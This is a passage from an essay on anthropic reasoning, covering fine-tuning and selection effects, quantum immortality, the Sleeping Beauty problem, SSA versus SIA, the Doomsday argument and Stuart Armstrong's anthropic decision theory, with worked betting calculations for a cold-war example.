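In the equivalent firing squad case, a prisoner has survived and knows it, but Sober has persuaded the prisoner to ignore this evidence. The prisoner doesn't know how good the marksmen are, and at first thinks they are equally likely to be experts or incompetent. An expert squad that meant to kill would miss one time in a million, and an incompetent one would miss one time in ten. Given that the prisoner is alive, the chance that the marksmen are experts is about one in 100,000 if they meant to kill, but still one in two if they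 meant to miss. Learning that they are experts therefore favours a plot to miss by about 50,000 to 1.

Sober accepted in 2019 that selection effects do not undermine the observation that only a narrow range of constants permits life. But Weisberg argues that once we know life exists, we learn nothing more about whether chance was responsible by discovering that life requires fine-tuning. Fumagalli replies that this discovery widens the gap between how likely life is under chance and how likely it is under rival explanations.

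Sober's later paper with William Roche, *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* (2019), treats selection effects as a matter of degree. Sober and Roche ask how much a change in the observation process alters the power of possible observations to discriminate between hypotheses. On this view, a selection effect can weaken a piece of evidence without destroying it.

### Quantum immortality

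One reader who commented under Armstrong's reply thought that anyone who accepts anthropic reasoning must also accept quantum immortality. This is the idea that, if the many-worlds interpretation is right, you will never experience your own death because there is always some branch in which you survive. Another reader replied that quantum immortality follows only if you take your future survival as given, not just your present survival.

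A reader's continuation of the dialogue, posted under the original, shows the difference. Brook asks whether building a bomb that will go off unless Brook wins tomorrow's Powerball jackpot would guarantee the experience of winning. The chance of winning is 1 in 292,201,338, and Brook being alive today doesn't improve it. If we instead assume that Brook is alive *tomorrow* and that the bomb never fails, then Brook has certainly won. But Brook has to decide whether to build the bomb before knowing the outcome.

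Even the survivors would mostly be disappointed if the bomb sometimes failed to kill. If it failed one time in 1,000, survivors who had lost the lottery would outnumber those who had won by about 292,000 to 1. The reader's Avery similarly predicts that Brook would most likely end up horribly maimed.

A believer in quantum immortality could answer that we should expect only futures we will experience. That is an additional assumption, which doesn't follow from the anthropic principle because the principle doesn't guarantee that we will survive. nostalgebraist2point0 recommends that predictions about cold wars be conditioned on a cold war occurring, but not necessarily on surviving it.

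The same goes for the cake. Suppose the 600 survivors each had to eat a second cake, with the same coin deciding whether it contained poison. Each can be certain of having survived the first cake but has only a 7/12 chance of surviving the second, so about 250 of them would die.

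## Anthropic decision theory and what it adds to the examples

Armstrong's argument about the poisoned cake excludes cases with duplicates, which are observers who cannot tell from their evidence which of them they are. SSA and SIA give different answers in such cases, and Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to handle them.

### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

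Under SSA, her reference class is the Beauties who actually wake in the experiment. At least one wakes however the coin lands, so she learns nothing from waking and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA also counts the Beauties who might have woken. There are three possible awakenings, one after heads and two after tails, and each belongs to a world with probability 1/2. The three are therefore equally likely, and since only one follows heads, the probability of heads is 1/3.

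Both answers are awkward. If Beauty says 1/3, she has lowered her probability of heads from 1/2 since Sunday, although she always knew that she would wake. If she says 1/2, she must raise it to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. The experimenters wake her on Monday either way, so they could wait until that night to toss the coin, and she would then be giving a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

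Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defends 1/3 with a variant in which the experimenters wake her on both days however the coin lands. She should then assign a probability of 1/4 to each of the four possible awakenings. If she learns that this is not the Tuesday awakening after heads, three equally likely possibilities remain.

SIA's answers become harder to accept with larger numbers. Nick Bostrom imagined two theories of the universe that physicists can't yet tell apart, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" who follows SIA tells the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary, and offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. Carlsmith is inclined to accept this conclusion because the case is Sleeping Beauty's problem with more awakenings.

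SSA leads to the Doomsday argument. If 200 billion people will ever live, a random one has an even chance of being among the first 100 billion. If 10 trillion people will, the chance is one in 100, so our early place in history seems to be evidence that humanity will end soon. Under SIA, the larger future also contains more people we might have been, which cancels the effect. The SSA result depends on the reference class. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong points out that if he counts himself among males, he should think males are more likely than females to die out, while a female friend who counts herself among females should think the opposite.

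### What the coupon is worth

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) recasts the puzzle as a decision about what to pay. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the most she should pay for it.

Her probability for tails doesn't settle how much she should pay, because after tails she faces the same offer twice and will presumably answer it the same way both times. Causal decision theory tells her to ignore the other purchase, since she doesn't cause it, while evidential decision theory tells her to count it. A Beauty who uses SIA and ignores the other purchase will pay up to £2/3, and so will a Beauty who uses SSA and counts it, so we can't tell from the price which probability she holds. If she uses SIA and counts both purchases, she will pay up to 80p, which is more than the plan she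 would have made on Sunday allows.

Armstrong instead starts from that plan. He uses the non-anthropic probability of each world, which is the probability judged by an outsider who does not use the fact of existing in it. For a fair coin this is 1/2, as everyone agrees. Suppose Beauty is a total utilitarian, who adds up the gains of everyone who exists. At a price of £x, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

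so she should buy at any price below £2/3. Now suppose she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average gain. Her expected gain is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should stop at £1/2. The first Beauty bets as if she accepted SIA, and the second as if she accepted SSA. They agree about the coin and about what every purchase will lead to, but they value the results differently.

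The average also depends on whom she includes. If she adds one bystander who never sees a coupon, her maximum price rises from 50p to 57p. With ten bystanders it is 65p, and it approaches the total utilitarian's 67p as the number grows. Armstrong compares this with SSA's reference class problem, where enlarging the class also moves the answers towards SIA's.

Selfishness is ambiguous. A Beauty who cares only about this particular body pays up to £2/3, while one who cares about whoever has her mind in a world where only one copy exists pays up to £1/2. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to redefine their own version of it would want to.

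### Linked decisions

Beauty can make a plan on Sunday because her later selves are identical to each other and will follow it. ADT extends the method to agents who are not identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents will make it true whenever they both believe it. For identical agents, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because they would still choose alike even if they both believed they would differ.

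An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities. Suppose the Beauties care only about raising money for the same cause, and each has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. They are no longer identical, but they can still safely assume that they will decide alike at any price below £2/3 or more than 5p above it.

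In harder cases the agents may prefer different linkings, and they then need a fair way to divide the gains. Armstrong does not supply one and says ADT is incomplete without one.

The presumptuous philosopher looks less strange under ADT. If the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of him and he is selfish in the second sense, he bets at even odds. If he is a total utilitarian, he still accepts the enormous odds, but only because a trillion trillion copies of him would collect the winnings.

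ADT also reproduces the Doomsday argument as a pattern of betting. Suppose an average utilitarian can choose between receiving £1 if humanity survives and £1 if an unrelated, equally probable event happens. They prefer the second bet, because survival means a larger population, in which £1 raises the average by less. The bettor doesn't believe extinction is likelier than the evidence suggests, though the choice looks that way to an onlooker.

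### Seven journals

Armstrong first posted the paper in October 2011 and explained it in six LessWrong posts, which he collected as *Anthropic Decision Theory* (2021). Between 2011 and 2017, he sent the paper to seven philosophy journals, including *Mind*, *Synthese* and *Philosophical Review*. All of them rejected it, some after asking for revisions. The Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, in September 2017.

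Armstrong says the reviewers either thought anthropic decision theory was unimportant or were committed to treating anthropics as a question about probability. Some complained about the explanation, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. We have only his side of this, and rejections on those grounds would be little evidence of whether the theory is right.

A LessWrong reader asked why anyone should discuss ADT when updateless decision theory had covered the same ground since 2009. That theory tells agents to follow the policy they would have chosen before they received their evidence. Armstrong agreed that ADT is only a fragment of it, applied to anthropic problems, and of no interest as decision theory. He had presented the fragment separately because people who work on anthropics could accept its principles without first accepting all of updateless decision theory, and because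 he hoped to lure them towards the larger theory.

### A thousand cold wars

Armstrong's report does not discuss the Cold War, so the following calculation, which applies ADT to it, is not his. It uses the figures from his bunker example. Safe and dangerous wars are equally likely beforehand, and humanity survives a safe war with probability 3/4 and a dangerous one with probability 1/4. Each surviving civilisation may buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the war was dangerous.

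If there is only one civilisation, the expected gain is

½ × 1/4 × (1 − x) − ½ × 3/4 × x = 1/8 − x/2.

The histories that end in extinction add nothing to the calculation, because nobody in them buys a coupon. Total and average utilitarians both pay up to £1/4 for a coupon, which matches the 1/4 probability of danger that Armstrong calculated with Bayes' rule.

Now suppose that 1,000 civilisations each go through a cold war, and that all of the wars are safe or all of them are dangerous, perhaps because species with nuclear weapons are generally careful or generally reckless. About 750 civilisations survive in the first case and 250 in the second. Counting one coupon per surviving civilisation, a total utilitarian's expected gain is

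½ × 250(1 − x) − ½ × 750x = 125 − 500x,

and the maximum price is still £1/4. Someone who averages over the survivors gets

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = 1/2 − x,

and pays up to £1/2, the price for someone who, like Avery, treats survival as no evidence.

| Civilisations facing the same danger | Total utilitarian pays up to | Average over survivors pays up to | Average over everyone up to the war pays up to |
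|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25p | 25p | 25p |
| 2 | 25p | 32p | 25p |
| 10 | 25p | 49p | 25p |
| 1,000 | 25p | 50p | 25p |

Suppose the coupon costs 40p. If the wars were dangerous, 250 civilisations gain 60p each, and if they were safe, 750 lose 40p each. The expected total is a loss of £75, but the expected average among survivors is a gain of 10p. Bettors who use the average care about how the typical survivor does, not how many civilisations lose the bet or how many died, so they aren't miscounting.

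In the last column, the average includes the dead, which restores the Bayesian price. The average then covers the same 1,000 populations whether the wars were safe or dangerous, so a purchase by 750 civilisations counts for three times as much as a purchase by 250. The match is exact only if we ignore people born after the war. If each surviving civilisation goes on to produce ten times as many people as had lived before, and the average includes them, the maximum price with 1,000 civilisations rises to about 45p.

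These prices don't depend on the civilisations deciding alike. If each one decided for itself and took the others' choices as fixed, the total utilitarian would still pay at most 25p, and the person who averages over the survivors of 1,000 civilisations would still pay at most 50p.

The disagreement appears only when every civilisation faces the same unknown danger. A commenter under *Anthropics made easy?* imagined 1,000 universes. Half have a dangerous Cold War, which one in 500 survives, and half have a safe one, which 499 in 500 survive. Of the 500 universes with survivors, 499 had the safe war, so the commenter concluded that updating towards safety is eminently reasonable. In that example the danger varies between universes, so even someone who averages over survivors would pay only 1/500 of a pound.

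The same calculation gives a much stranger result for the uranium ball. Suppose there are 10⁴⁰ identical Brooks, either all holding uranium or all holding some other metal, and each is initially 99.9% sure that the ball is uranium. If it is, about 10¹⁰ of them are still alive after 100 microseconds, on the earlier figures. A Brook who cares only about the average gain among surviving Brooks would then pay up to 99.9p for a coupon that pays £1 if the ball is uranium, while one who adds up the gains would pay practically nothing.

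### Can we ignore SSA and SIA?

In his reply to the dialogue, Armstrong said that the Cold War example needs neither SSA nor SIA. He is right if there is only one civilisation, since both rules then give danger a probability of 1/4. With 1,000 civilisations, SIA still gives 1/4, but SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only survivors. Armstrong later found that an anthropic shadow would exist under similar assumptions.

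His first attempt at a general rule had a related problem. In the second half of *Anthropics made easy?* (2018), he proposed starting with a prior and updating on the fact that a being like you exists somewhere in the universe. He noticed that in an infinite universe this rule gives no update about how readily life arises, because someone like you exists however rare life is. The rule has the same problem with the Cold War. If the universe contains countless copies of our history, some copy of you survives even a very dangerous war, so your survival would be no evidence of how dangerous it was, which contradicts the first half of the post.

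Armstrong soon marked everything after the Cold War argument as obsolete. He told a commenter that no theory of anthropic probability works when there are duplicates, and that "it's all a question of decision theory, not probability."

In January 2019 he instead limited the problem by proposing that we normally reason as if the universe were too small to contain a second copy of anyone. This still allows a universe 10³⁰⁰ times the size of the one we can observe. He estimated that if we packed the observable universe with people who started out identical, ten seconds of separate experience would make them all different. Without duplicates, SIA and SSA give almost exactly the same answers as ordinary updating, if SSA's reference class includes only people whose experience is indistinguishable from yours.

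A thousand civilisations fit easily into such a universe, so the restriction doesn't make the bettors in the table agree, but it does support Armstrong's claim about belief. If only one civilisation contains you, your chance of surviving was 3/4 if the universe is safe and 1/4 if it is dangerous, so you should put the probability of danger at 1/4 however many other civilisations there are. Only a wider reference class, such as all survivors, returns the probability to 1/2, and Armstrong thinks the choice of a wider class is usually a matter of ethics and decision theory.

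Carlsmith objects to replacing anthropic probabilities with decisions, because people with quite different values and theories of how to choose still want to know whether the Doomsday argument is sound or whether the universe is infinite. Telling them how a total utilitarian would bet doesn't answer that. Elsewhere in the series, he compares the distinction between probabilities and decisions to the difference between believing that a dog exists and loving it. He also admits that his preferred rule, SIA, makes him certain that the universe is infinite but breaks down when he applies it to infinite universes.

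Armstrong is willing to say that there is a 50% chance that a duplicate of you exists. He refuses only to give a probability that you are the duplicate, and when someone asks for one, he wants to know what they need it for. The danger of the Cold War is a fact about the world, not about which observer you are, so on his view it can have a probability.

Carlsmith's other worry is harder to answer. ADT has to start from non-anthropic probabilities, and he asks where we can get them if choosing them already raises anthropic questions. In the Cold War example, they can come from the person in the 1956 bunker, but in the argument from design they would have to come from Monton's imagined observer, who is unaware of being alive.
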